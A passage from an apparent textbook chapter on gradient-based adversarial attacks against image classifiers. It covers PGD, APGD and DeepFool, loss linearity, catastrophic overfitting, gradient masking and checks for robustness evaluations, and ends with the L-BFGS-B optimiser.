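where g^(k) is the input gradient at the current image x^(k), α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. Under ℓ∞, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. Under ℓ2, the attacker steps along the gradient and shortens any perturbation longer than ε. Clipping to the pixel range afterwards can only shorten it further.

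A small example shows why recomputing helps. Suppose that changing two mid-grey pixels by δ_1 and δ_2 raises the loss by

2δ_1 − δ_2 + 30δ_1δ_2

and that ε = 0.1. At the original image the gradient is (2, −1), so FGSM moves to (0.1, −0.1). The linearised loss predicts a rise of 0.3, but the actual rise is zero, because the product term cancels it.

PGD with α = 0.05 starts the same way, moving to (0.05, −0.05). The gradient there is (0.5, 0.5), so the second pixel reverses direction and the next step reaches (0.1, 0). The third step would take the first pixel to 0.15, but projection brings it back to 0.1, giving (0.1, 0.05). The fourth step reaches (0.1, 0.1), where the loss has risen by 0.4, the maximum for any allowed perturbation.

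### Step size, number of steps and random starts

With α = 0.2, the same attack jumps endlessly between (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) and never raises the loss above its starting value. With α = 0.005, ten steps reach only (0.05, −0.02) and raise the loss by 0.09. An evaluator who saw only the final losses could take either result as a sign of robustness.

A sensible step is small compared with ε, but all the steps together can cover more than ε. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for ε = 0.3 on MNIST, and 7 steps of 2 for ε = 8 on CIFAR-10. These steps can cover up to 0.4 and 14 in total, which leaves some steps for changing direction.

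The result of PGD also depends on where it starts. For example, a classifier with a single input u might give the correct class a logit of 1 and the two wrong classes logits of u and −u. At u = 0, the two wrong classes' contributions to the gradient cancel, so the gradient is zero. PGD started there never moves, although the label changes just beyond u = 1 and u = −1. The gradient is nonzero everywhere else, which is one reason to start from a random point within the allowed region.

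PGD can also miss the best perturbation when it runs from a single random start. In the two-pixel example, a run that starts at (−0.05, −0.1) moves to the corner (−0.1, −0.1) and stays there with a rise of 0.2, half of what is possible. The usual precaution is to run the attack from several random points and count it as successful if any run changes the label.

Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of extra steps and restarts on networks they had adversarially trained with PGD:

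| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy, MNIST (ε = 0.3) | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (ε = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% | – |

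Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack by more than ten percentage points. The gap can be much larger for a network trained on FGSM examples. Goodfellow and colleagues used this training to cut their maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, but Mądry and colleagues found that, for large ε, networks trained this way overfit to the one-step examples and showed no robustness to PGD.

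They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD. The MNIST results suggest some caution in using that conjecture for evaluation, because running PGD from twenty starts instead of one lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points. Small differences in loss can therefore decide whether an image counts as robust.

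### Letting the attack choose its step size

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that when PGD uses a fixed step size, the loss tends to plateau after a few iterations, below the highest attainable value. Very small steps delay the plateau but do not improve the result. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength, because a thousand steps of the wrong size may achieve no more than twenty.

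Their replacement, Auto-PGD or APGD, adjusts the step from the progress of the attack. It works as follows:

1. It starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the allowed region from one side to the other.
2. Each new move combines three quarters of the current projected step with one quarter of the previous move. This carry-over, called momentum, damps sudden reversals.
3. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step if it left the step unchanged at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.
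4. After halving, it goes back to the best point found so far.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations, and the gaps between checkpoints then shrink to 6%. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The early steps search widely, and the later ones refine the best candidate. In the two-pixel example, steps of 0.2 and 0.1 cycle without reaching the maximum, while steps of 0.05 find it, so halving the step size twice would be enough for plain PGD.

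Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was modest. Accuracy under attack averaged 54.00% with APGD and 54.84% with the fixed-step version that did best most often. Maximising the negative of the margin instead of the cross-entropy had a larger effect, lowering average accuracy to 50.42% with the same fixed-step version and 49.46% with APGD.

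Most of the cases where APGD did worse involved models with masked gradients, where a fixed step of 2ε worked best. Its main advantage is that the evaluator chooses only the number of iterations, which removes one way of testing a defence with too weak an attack. Croce and Hein included two versions of APGD in AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

### DeepFool: stepping to the boundary

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the label, whereas PGD uses whatever budget the attacker gives it. DeepFool linearises the function that determines the label and steps to the point where that linear approximation changes sign.

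With two classes, let the label be the sign of a function f(x). Near x,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f·δ

The shortest δ that makes the right-hand side zero points straight at the estimated boundary:

δ = −f(x)·∇f / ‖∇f‖2²

The length of DeepFool's step is |f(x)| / ‖∇f‖2, the height of the function divided by its slope. If f is linear, this is the exact distance to the boundary. Otherwise, DeepFool recomputes f and ∇f at the new point and repeats until the label changes. Finally, it lengthens the total perturbation by 2%, because the steps can converge to the boundary without crossing it.

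With a single input, the step becomes −f(x)/f′(x), which is Newton's method for finding a root. For example, f(x) = x² − 2 has a boundary at √2. At x = 1, f is −1 and the slope is 2, so the first step goes to 1.5. The next two steps reach 1.4167 and 1.4142.

DeepFool, however, stops at 1.5 because f is already positive there. With the extra 2%, it returns a perturbation of 0.51, although 0.4142 would bring the input to the boundary. Starting from x = 2, the steps approach √2 from above and never pass it, so the extra 2% is needed to change the label. Newton's method finds a root quickly, but with several input variables the boundary is a surface, and the point the steps reach may not be the nearest one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

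With many classes, DeepFool estimates a distance to each wrong class k:

|z_k − z_y| / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_y‖2

where y is the originally predicted class. It steps towards the class with the smallest estimated distance, and repeats the comparison at the new point. That class need not be the runner-up. A wrong class whose logit is 1 behind, with a slope of 2, is 0.5 away, while another that is 2 behind, with a slope of 10, is only 0.2 away. The comparison requires a gradient for every class it considers, so one iteration costs more than one iteration of PGD. For other norms, the attacker divides by the dual norm of the slope, which is ‖∇z_k − ∇z_y‖1 for an ℓ∞ distance.

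In the three-class toy example, DeepFool estimates a distance of 0.25 to class 2, which is the true minimum distance, and 0.5 to class 3. Multiplying all the logits by 100 defeats attacks on the cross-entropy, but it doesn't change either estimate because it scales each height and slope equally. DeepFool also solves the example with logits 1, u and −u in one step because it considers the two wrong classes separately.

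Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation, as a fraction of the image's own ℓ2 norm, and the time per image:

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | Szegedy and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 in 0.11 s | 1.0 in 0.02 s | 0.25 in over 4 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 in 1.1 s | 0.12 in 0.18 s | 0.024 in over 50 s |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 in 0.8 s | 0.047 in 0.08 s | – |

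DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. The comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage, though. It used one ε for a whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of images, so many images were changed more than necessary. It also measured the perturbations in ℓ2, while FGSM's sign step is designed for ℓ∞. Under ℓ∞, the FGSM perturbations were roughly two to three times the size of DeepFool's.

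A crude attack can also give a misleading measure of a defence's effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and tracked its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM measurements were overestimates of the training's effect, and they did not show a loss of robustness that the DeepFool measurements showed after the first extra pass through the data.

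### Matching the attack to the question

PGD or APGD is the better choice for fixed-budget questions, such as how many images a model still classifies correctly at ε = 8/255. DeepFool does not use ε and can overshoot. In the example f(x) = x² − 2, DeepFool's perturbation is 0.51, so an evaluator relying on it would count the input as robust at ε = 0.45. PGD would move the input to 1.45, which is past the boundary.

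DeepFool suits minimum-norm questions and needs little enough computation to run on large datasets. PGD with a budget of 1 could move the same input to 2, more than twice as far as necessary. An evaluator can still use PGD to estimate the minimum distance by searching over ε, lowering it after each success and raising it after each failure. Ten rounds of halving narrow the range by a factor of about 1,000, but at 100 steps per round they require 1,000 gradient computations.

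### Changes to the update rule in 2025 and 2026

The sign function gives a pixel with a small derivative the same step as a pixel with a large one. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that taking the sign amounts to dividing each derivative by its absolute value. They instead divide by the root mean square of that pixel's derivatives over all the steps so far, which turns PGD into AdaGrad, an optimiser used in training. If a pixel's derivative is 1 at the first step and 0.1 at the second, the sign rule takes two equal steps, while AdaGrad's second step is about 0.14 times the size of its first, before the general reduction in step size that it applies over time.

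They attacked ResNet-34, an undefended ImageNet network, with ten steps and ε = 8/255, and tested whether the resulting adversarial examples also fooled two other networks. MI-FGSM is an older attack that takes the sign of an accumulated gradient, and AdaMI is their adaptive version of it.

| Attack | Success on ResNet-34 | Transfer to Inception v3 | Transfer to Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.7% | 20.5% | 12.2% |
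| APGD | 99.6% | 20.8% | 11.5% |
| AdaGrad | 99.8% | 21.4% | 14.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 36.8% | 26.0% |
| AdaMI | 100% | 38.4% | 28.0% |

With full access to the network, every attack succeeds almost every time, so the first column can't show which attack would best measure a robust model. Momentum accounts for most of the improvement in transfer, and the adaptive scaling adds one or two points. AdaMI took 23.8 seconds, compared with 20.9 for MI-FGSM, and its images differed more from the originals on a standard measure of image quality. Tao and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges, but the proof assumes that the loss is concave over the allowed region, with a single peak or plateau. They justify this assumption by the region's small size, which seems optimistic given how many separate maxima Mądry and colleagues found.

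A better update rule still depends on informative gradients. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers by having them guess a label and rewarding correct guesses. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 56% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5% for the same network with ordinary training, while its accuracy on clean images was only 2 to 3 points lower. Its gradients were smaller and their directions were unstable. A sign step has the same length however small the gradient is, so the unstable directions are the more likely reason that PGD was less effective under ℓ∞.

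Adversarial examples made on ordinarily trained networks still fooled these classifiers. Zou and colleagues conclude that the training made adversarial examples harder to find but did not remove them, so the 56% overstates the network's robustness.

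## Checking the linear approximation and the gradient

An attack that follows the gradient can miss nearby adversarial examples for two reasons. The loss may curve away from its linearisation within the budget ε, so that a direction that works at x stops working further out. Or the gradient may be useless at x itself, because it is zero, wrong or random. Recomputing the gradient at each step corrects for curvature, but it doesn't help if the gradient is useless, however many steps the attack takes.

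### Measuring the curvature

For a twice-differentiable loss, Taylor's theorem gives the error of the linearisation exactly:

L(x + δ) = L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives at some point on the line from x to x + δ, and the last term is the remainder. If the curvature is at most M in every direction, the remainder is at most M‖δ‖2²/2. In practice, nobody knows M for a deep network. For a CIFAR-10 image, H has about 9.4 million entries.

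It is easier to compare the loss with its linearisation directly. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define the local linearity measure as the largest gap between the two within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ|, over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Therefore, no perturbation within the budget can raise the loss by more than ε‖g‖1 + γ. A small gradient doesn't guarantee robustness unless γ is also small. Finding γ requires a search, for which Qin and colleagues used 50 gradient steps. Their values are lower bounds on γ, and gradients that mislead an attack could also mislead this search.

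A two-class linear classifier illustrates what the measure detects. Suppose the score in favour of the correct class is 4, ‖w‖1 = 20 and ε = 0.1. The loss is log(1 + e^−4), or 0.018, and it initially rises by 0.018 per unit fall in the score. The sign step lowers the score by 2, so the linearisation predicts a rise of 0.036. The loss at a score of 2 is 0.127, so the true rise is 0.109, three times the prediction. The direction of the step is still exactly right, as it always is for logistic regression. All the curvature comes from the logarithm and the exponential in the loss.

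The linear approximation can also predict the effect of a step correctly while the attack misses a much better perturbation. Suppose that changing two mid-grey pixels by δ_1 and δ_2 raises the loss by δ_1 + 50δ_2². The gradient at the original image is (1, 0), and with ε = 0.1 the sign step raises the loss by 0.1, as predicted. But the perturbation (0.1, 0.1) raises it by 0.6. Recomputing the gradient after the first step gives (1, 0) again, so only an attack with a random start would find the better perturbation.

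Size and direction therefore need separate tests. One forward pass at x + δ tests the predicted size. To test the direction, an evaluator can run an iterated attack from several starting points and see whether it reaches a higher loss at the same ε. Repeating the size test on the logits shows how much of the curvature comes from the network and how much from the softmax and the logarithm.

### Why ReLU networks are exactly linear only in tiny regions

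As long as no ReLU unit switches between passing its input and outputting zero, every layer of a ReLU network is a linear map plus a constant, so the logits are exactly linear functions of the pixels. This holds only up to the nearest point where any unit switches, and in a wide network some unit is always close to switching.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studied this in untrained networks with one hidden layer and a single output, whose sign gives the label. The input x has d entries and length √d. Each hidden unit receives w·x, which varies like a standard normal variable. Its weight vector w has length about 1, so the distance from x to the point where the unit switches is about |w·x|. With 1,000 units, the smallest of these distances is about 0.001.

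Adversarial examples on these networks lie at a distance of about 1, roughly a thousand times as far. With 784 inputs, a step of that length in a random direction switches about 11 of the 1,000 units (1.1%). The switched units' contributions to the gradient have random signs and partly cancel, so the gradient changes by only about 15% of its length.

Bubeck and colleagues distinguish three scales. At distances much smaller than 1, few or no units switch. At distances well below √d, the gradient changes little compared with its own length, so the network is nearly linear. At distances around √d, the function may be very complicated. Adversarial examples fall in the nearly linear range because the output and the length of its gradient both stay roughly constant as d grows, so a single gradient step of roughly constant length changes the output's sign. This step is about 3.6% of the input's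 length for 784 inputs and 0.26% for a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

As long as the width is not exponential in d, the proof covers smooth activations, and also ReLU when there are somewhat more units than inputs. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) proves a similar result for a wider range of activations. In Bubeck and colleagues' experiments, one step changed the sign of the output for all 10,000 samples once d and the width both exceeded 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but needed a larger d and width.

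These results support Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that near-linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples. But the weights are random, and training could make a network either more linear or less linear.

### Trained networks at the distance of adversarial examples

In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) measured how the gradient changes around test images in two attack-resistant networks, one for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-100. They moved away from each image in 100 equal steps, up to an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-100. At each step they recorded the total change in the gradient as a fraction of its original length.

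The gradient hardly changed in random directions. Each step along the gradient changed it very little, but the changes added up to a larger total that varied widely between images. The average total was nearly the same for both networks, although the ImageNet images have 49 times as many values. Theory predicts that, for random networks, the relative change shrinks as images grow. The measurements support the weaker claim that the gradient at x stays informative within the usual perturbation budget.

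Melamed and colleagues also compared the logits along the path from an image to its adversarial example with the values the linearisation predicts. The two were close in the examples they plot, but less close for an image on which AutoAttack had failed. They conjecture that networks are less linear around images that are hard to attack. If so, the linearisation is least reliable on the images that most affect a robustness estimate.

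The MALT attack provides indirect evidence of near-linearity. It ranks the wrong classes by DeepFool's distance estimate, the gap in logits divided by the slope, calculated once at the original image x. It then runs APGD towards the nine classes with the smallest estimates, whereas AutoAttack's targeted attacks use the nine with the highest logits. On five robust ImageNet networks, MALT left accuracy 0.02 to 0.06 points lower than AutoAttack did, in about a fifth of the time. For one image, the class that worked had only the 52nd highest logit. A ranking made at x would be unlikely to pick such classes if the slopes changed completely along the attack's path.

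These results all concern networks built to resist attack, and ordinary networks may be less linear. In 2026, Zou and colleagues measured the angle between successive gradients during a PGD attack on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. Its cosine was about 0.8, where a linear function would give 1, so the gradient turned by about 37 degrees between steps of ℓ2 length 0.3 or less. One gradient may well be enough to cover the median distance of 0.09 that Finlay and colleagues measured on their undefended network, but it is a poor guide over distances many times longer.

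### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training usually makes the loss more linear, but training on single-step attacks can do the opposite. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples. It correctly classified 90.3% of clean images, 95.1% of FGSM examples and 0.0% of PGD examples. Accuracy was higher under FGSM than on clean images, a sign that FGSM no longer found damaging perturbations.

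Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. Training on FGSM examples is meant to lower the loss only at the point where the sign step lands. It can do this by keeping the loss low throughout the allowed region, as the defender wants, or by bending the loss surface so that the sign step misses the points where the loss is high.

For example, take a black pixel, which can only brighten, and suppose that brightening it by t raises the loss by

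400t(0.1 − t)

With ε = 0.1, the slope at t = 0 is 40, so the linearisation predicts a rise of 4 for the full step. The actual rise is zero, so the image looks safe under FGSM. Halfway through the step, the loss has risen by 1, which is enough to change the label in a two-class model. PGD with small steps would find that point easily.

Qin and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on PGD examples made with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps and tracked γ on the training images at ε = 8/255. γ was of the order of 10 with one or two steps and 0.1 with four or more. With two classes, a loss of 0.69 is enough to change the label, so an error of 10 makes the linearisation useless for predicting the damage.

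They then added γ and the size of the predicted rise to the training loss as penalties. On one architecture, the accuracy of the network trained this way fell from 54.2% under a weak 20-step attack to 51.1% under the strongest attack they tried. With ordinary adversarial training on the same architecture, accuracy fell from 56.8% to 48.8%, so testing with only the weak attack would have wrongly made ordinary adversarial training look more robust.

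Single-step training is appealing because it is fast. An earlier shortcut, "free" adversarial training, uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights, and trains several times in a row on the same batch. Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, note that it still took over 10 hours on CIFAR-10, where standard training takes minutes. They went back to FGSM but started it from a random perturbation. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that their networks were comparable in robustness to PGD-trained ones, even against strong attacks.

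Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that a random start only partly solves catastrophic overfitting, that free training is also prone to it, and that stopping training early gives worse networks. Their remedy, GradAlign, encourages the gradient to point the same way at an image and at a random point nearby. It prevented catastrophic overfitting but slowed training, because it requires differentiating the gradient itself.

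Researchers later looked for versions that need less computation. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises the gap between the loss and its linearisation at the attacked point, which avoids Qin and colleagues' separate search for the largest gap. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that aligning the logits instead of the gradients halves GradAlign's training time and works better. They could also drop the alignment and only add noise to the images. With any training method, an evaluator can detect the collapse by comparing accuracy under FGSM with accuracy under PGD.

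### How rounding can remove the gradient

Gradient masking does not require a strangely shaped loss. A confident classifier and ordinary computer arithmetic are enough. In 32-bit floating point, the next number above 1 is 1 + 2^−23, and anything less than half that far above 1 rounds to 1. With two classes and a margin of m, softmax gives the correct class the probability

p = 1/(1 + e^−m)

When the margin m exceeds 24 ln 2, or about 16.6, e^−m falls below 2^−24, and both the denominator and p round to 1. The input gradient of the cross-entropy is (p − 1)∇m, where ∇m is the gradient of the margin. If the program calculates it from the rounded p, the result is exactly zero, and the untargeted attack never changes the original image.

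The true gradient at a margin of 17 is about −4 × 10^−8 times ∇m. This is tiny, but FGSM uses only its sign. A program that calculates log(1 + e^−m) without first rounding p keeps the gradient nonzero until e^−m rounds to zero, at a margin of about 100.

Changing the loss is a more reliable fix. If the loss is the negative of the margin, its gradient is −∇m however confident the model is. A targeted cross-entropy also helps, because when the target's probability is small, the loss is large and its gradient is close to ∇m. But a program that computes the probability before taking the logarithm also fails at a margin of about 100, where the probability rounds to zero.

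### Defensive distillation and other masked gradients

Papernot and colleagues' defensive distillation produced margins of this size. The defender trains a first network with all logits divided by a temperature T, such as 100, before the softmax, then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. The defender sets T back to 1 at deployment. A margin that was 5 after division by T = 100 during training is now 500, and the probability of the correct class rounds to 1. Carlini and Wagner measured an average absolute logit of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

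Setting T back to 1 multiplies every logit by 100, which masks the gradient as in the toy classifier. An attacker can divide the logits by 100 to get a usable gradient without changing the classifier's decisions. The deployment step therefore added no robustness, although it defeated attacks that used the softmax output. Carlini and Wagner's successful attacks used the logits instead.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed how common the problem was. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and circumvented seven. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sets out their classification of defences that necessarily mask gradients, in which each class has its own remedy.

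Some defences "shatter" the gradient, meaning that they make it missing or incorrect. For example, rounding each pixel to the nearest eighth gives a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass but treats it as the identity in the backward pass, since rounding changes a pixel's value only slightly.

Other defences randomise the network or the input, for instance by resizing each image by a random amount. One gradient then reflects only one random draw, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws.

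A defence can also run the image through a network repeatedly, using each output as the next input. The backward pass then has so many layers that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker avoids this by rewriting the problem so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the whole loop.

The remedies show that full access matters because an attacker who knows the defence can design an attack around it. Running a standard attack unchanged may measure only how well the defence blocks that attack.

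### Diagnostic checks

Several checks need no knowledge of how a defence works. They compare results that must follow a certain order if the attacks are working properly.

An evaluator can first compare a single-step attack with an iterated one at the same ε. The iterated attack should fool the model on at least as many images. If it fools the model on fewer, its step size is wrong or the gradients are unreliable.

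The next check is to raise ε. Every perturbation allowed at a small limit is still allowed at a larger one, so accuracy should never rise. With no limit, the attacker can replace the whole image, and success should reach 100%. Under ℓ∞, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 0.5 is already enough to turn any image into the same uniform grey. The model gives that grey image a single label, so on ten equally common classes, an attack that leaves accuracy above 10% has failed.

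The third comparison is with attacks that don't use the model's gradients. AutoAttack includes one, Square Attack, which changes randomly chosen squares of the image, along with three attacks that do use gradients: two versions of APGD and the minimum-norm attack FAB. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) relies on AutoAttack because its settings are fixed and its attacks are diverse. An attacker with full access could also run Square Attack, so if a query-only attack or a transferred adversarial example succeeds on an image where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack missed an adversarial example that this attacker could have found.

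The remaining checks examine a single run. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor et al., 2021) distinguishes failures caused by the loss surface, such as masked gradients, from failures of the attack's optimisation. One indicator flags a run that passed through an adversarial example but ended at a point that is not adversarial. Many attacks return only the last point, so they discard the adversarial example. Pintor and colleagues found this flaw in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. Returning the best point found during the run fixes it. Other indicators flag zero gradients and attacks that stop while the loss is still improving.

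An evaluation can pass these checks and still be unsound. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a longer checklist, whose items they called "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through that list item by item and reports results for PGD with 20 and 100 steps, transferred examples and a brute-force random search. These results are more informative than PGD alone, but an attack designed for the specific defence may still do better than all of these attacks.

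### Applying the checks to reinforcement learning

Zou and colleagues used an ℓ2 PGD attack with a limit of 7.0, 250 iterations and steps of 0.3. Under this attack, the reward-trained network was 56% accurate and the ordinary one 5%. The limit is very large, enough to change every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 32/255.

Zou and colleagues report no single-step attack, so the first comparison isn't possible, but the effect of raising ε looks suspicious. Accuracy was 71% at ε = 0.5, 69% at 2.0 and 56% at 7.0. Raising ε fourteenfold made the model misclassify only about another 15% of the images, which suggests that the attack made no progress on most images.

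Attacks that avoid the reward-trained network's own gradients lowered its accuracy much more than attacks that use them. In the transfer experiment, the network had 48.8% accuracy on PGD examples made on itself and 8.3% on examples made on the ordinary network. Under AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, the reward-trained network had 12.0% accuracy and the ordinary one had 11.6%. Zou and colleagues don't state the norm for AutoAttack, so the transfer result is the clearer evidence.

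Their figures for two norms allow an even stricter test. If no colour value changes by more than 16/255, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is at most 16/255 × √3,072, or about 3.48. An ℓ2 attack with a limit of 3.5 can therefore use every perturbation available to an ℓ∞ attack with a limit of 16/255, so a perfect ℓ2 attack would leave accuracy no higher than the ℓ∞ attack does.

| ℓ∞ limit | Larger ℓ2 limit | Ordinary training, accuracy under ℓ∞ | Ordinary training, accuracy under ℓ2 | Reward training, accuracy under ℓ∞ | Reward training, accuracy under ℓ2 |
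|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.0 | 47.9% | 25.4% | 49.3% | 70.1% |
| 8/255 | 2.0 | 13.4% | 17.6% | 15.8% | 69.1% |
| 16/255 | 3.5 | 0.3% | 14.3% | 4.2% | 65.5% |

In the last row, the ℓ2 attack missed adversarial examples for at least 61% of the test images. It also missed some, though far fewer, on the ordinary network. The same reasoning applies to the headline accuracy of 56% at a limit of 7.0, because every perturbation allowed at 3.5 is also allowed at 7.0. If the two sets of figures describe the same network, its true accuracy at 7.0 is at most 4.2%. Small differences between training runs could not explain a gap this large.

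Zou and colleagues suggest that the sign step does better because it discards the gradient information that their training disrupts. That may be part of the reason, but in theory the ℓ2 step also ignores the overall size of the gradient. In practice, code for the ℓ2 step often guards against division by zero, which can shrink the step when the gradient is extremely small, while the sign step keeps its full size. Near-zero gradients on confidently classified images would also explain why accuracy barely fell as the budget grew. Counting such images would test this. Zou and colleagues also used CleverHans for their PGD attacks, so discarded successes may have raised the figures, especially when successive steps pointed in opposing directions.

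The evidence is better for their combination of reward training and adversarial training. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the combination kept 38.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 25.1% for ordinary adversarial training, and also did better under AutoAttack. But the adversarial training used FGSM examples limited to 3/255, so it is a weak baseline. Mądry and colleagues' larger network, trained on multi-step attacks, kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

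## How L-BFGS-B minimises a function within bounds

Plain projected gradient descent uses each gradient for one step and then discards it, whereas L-BFGS-B keeps the last few to estimate the curvature. Byrd, Lu and colleagues (1995), in *A limited memory algorithm for bound constrained optimization*, presented it as a solver for large problems of the form

minimise f(x), with l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i for every coordinate i

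An earlier technical report by Byrd, Lu and Nocedal, *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*, describes the steps and how much computation they take. The user supplies a routine that returns f and its gradient g at any point. The solver needs no other information about f, so it works the same way for any f, including the objective of the 2013 attack. It moves against the gradient because it minimises f.

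Take this function of two variables as an example:

f(x) = 5(x_1 − 1.2)² + 10(x_2 − 0.5)²

The function f has its minimum at (1.2, 0.5). If both coordinates must lie between 0 and 1, the minimum moves to (1, 0.5), where f is 0.2.

### Newton's method and its cost

Newton's method approximates f near the current point by a quadratic:

f(x + p) ≈ f(x) + g·p + ½ pᵀHp

H is the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. If f curves upwards in every direction, H is positive definite and the quadratic has a single minimum, at the step

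p = −H⁻¹g

With one variable, the step is −f′/f″. This is the root-finding iteration behind DeepFool, applied to the slope of f instead of f itself.

At (0.9, 0.3) in the example, g = (−3, −4) and H is diagonal with entries 10 and 20. The Newton step is (0.3, 0.2), which lands exactly on the unconstrained minimum. No step straight down the gradient can reach that minimum, because the gradient alone doesn't show that f is twice as curved in the second coordinate. The best such step ends at (1.08, 0.54).

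The difficulty is the size of H. A colour photograph of 221 by 221 pixels has n = 146,523 values, so H has about 21.5 billion entries and takes 172 GB at 8 bytes each, or 86 GB if only one of each symmetric pair is stored. Computing H would need roughly one extra pass through the network per column, and solving for the step would take about 10^15 operations. Newton's method repeats all of this at every iteration.

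### Estimating curvature from successive gradients

A quasi-Newton method replaces H with an approximation B, which it builds from gradients it has already computed. After each step it records two vectors, known together as a correction pair:

s = x_new − x_old
y = g_new − g_old

Here y is a change in the gradient and has nothing to do with the correct class. If f is quadratic, then Hs = y exactly. For other smooth functions, y is s multiplied by the average Hessian along the step. It therefore makes sense to require that the new approximation satisfies the secant condition:

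B_new s = y

With one variable, this fixes B as y/s, the change in slope per unit of distance. With n variables, it gives n equations for n(n + 1)/2 unknown entries, so many matrices qualify. The BFGS update picks one of them by correcting the previous B:

B_new = B − (Bs)(Bs)ᵀ / (sᵀBs) + yyᵀ / (s·y)

The first correction removes the old estimate of the curvature along s, and the second adds the measured curvature. Multiplying the formula by s gives Bs − Bs + y = y, as the secant condition requires.

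The update requires s·y to be positive. Multiplying both sides of the secant condition by sᵀ gives sᵀB_new s = s·y, so a negative s·y would give B_new negative curvature along s. The quadratic would then have no minimum, and a step based on it could lead uphill.

A very small positive s·y also causes trouble. Suppose s = (0.1, 0) and y = (0.0001, 1). Then s·y is 0.00001, and the last term of the update adds a curvature of about 100,000 in the second coordinate. The solver would hardly move that coordinate for some time afterwards, although the pair provides no evidence of such strong curvature there. Byrd and colleagues therefore keep a pair only if s·y is greater than a small constant times ‖y‖². This limits the curvature that a single pair can add. When they discard a pair, they keep the older ones, so the stored pairs may come from steps taken some time ago.

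### Storing a few pairs instead of a matrix

BFGS avoids second derivatives, but its B is still a full n by n matrix. The limited-memory version, L-BFGS, never forms this matrix. Liu and Nocedal's *On the Limited Memory BFGS Method for Large Scale Optimization* describes the method for problems without bounds. L-BFGS stores the last m correction pairs and defines B by applying those m updates to a starting matrix θI, where I is the identity matrix and θ is a single number. Implementations usually set θ to (y·y)/(s·y) for the newest pair, a rough measure of the typical curvature.

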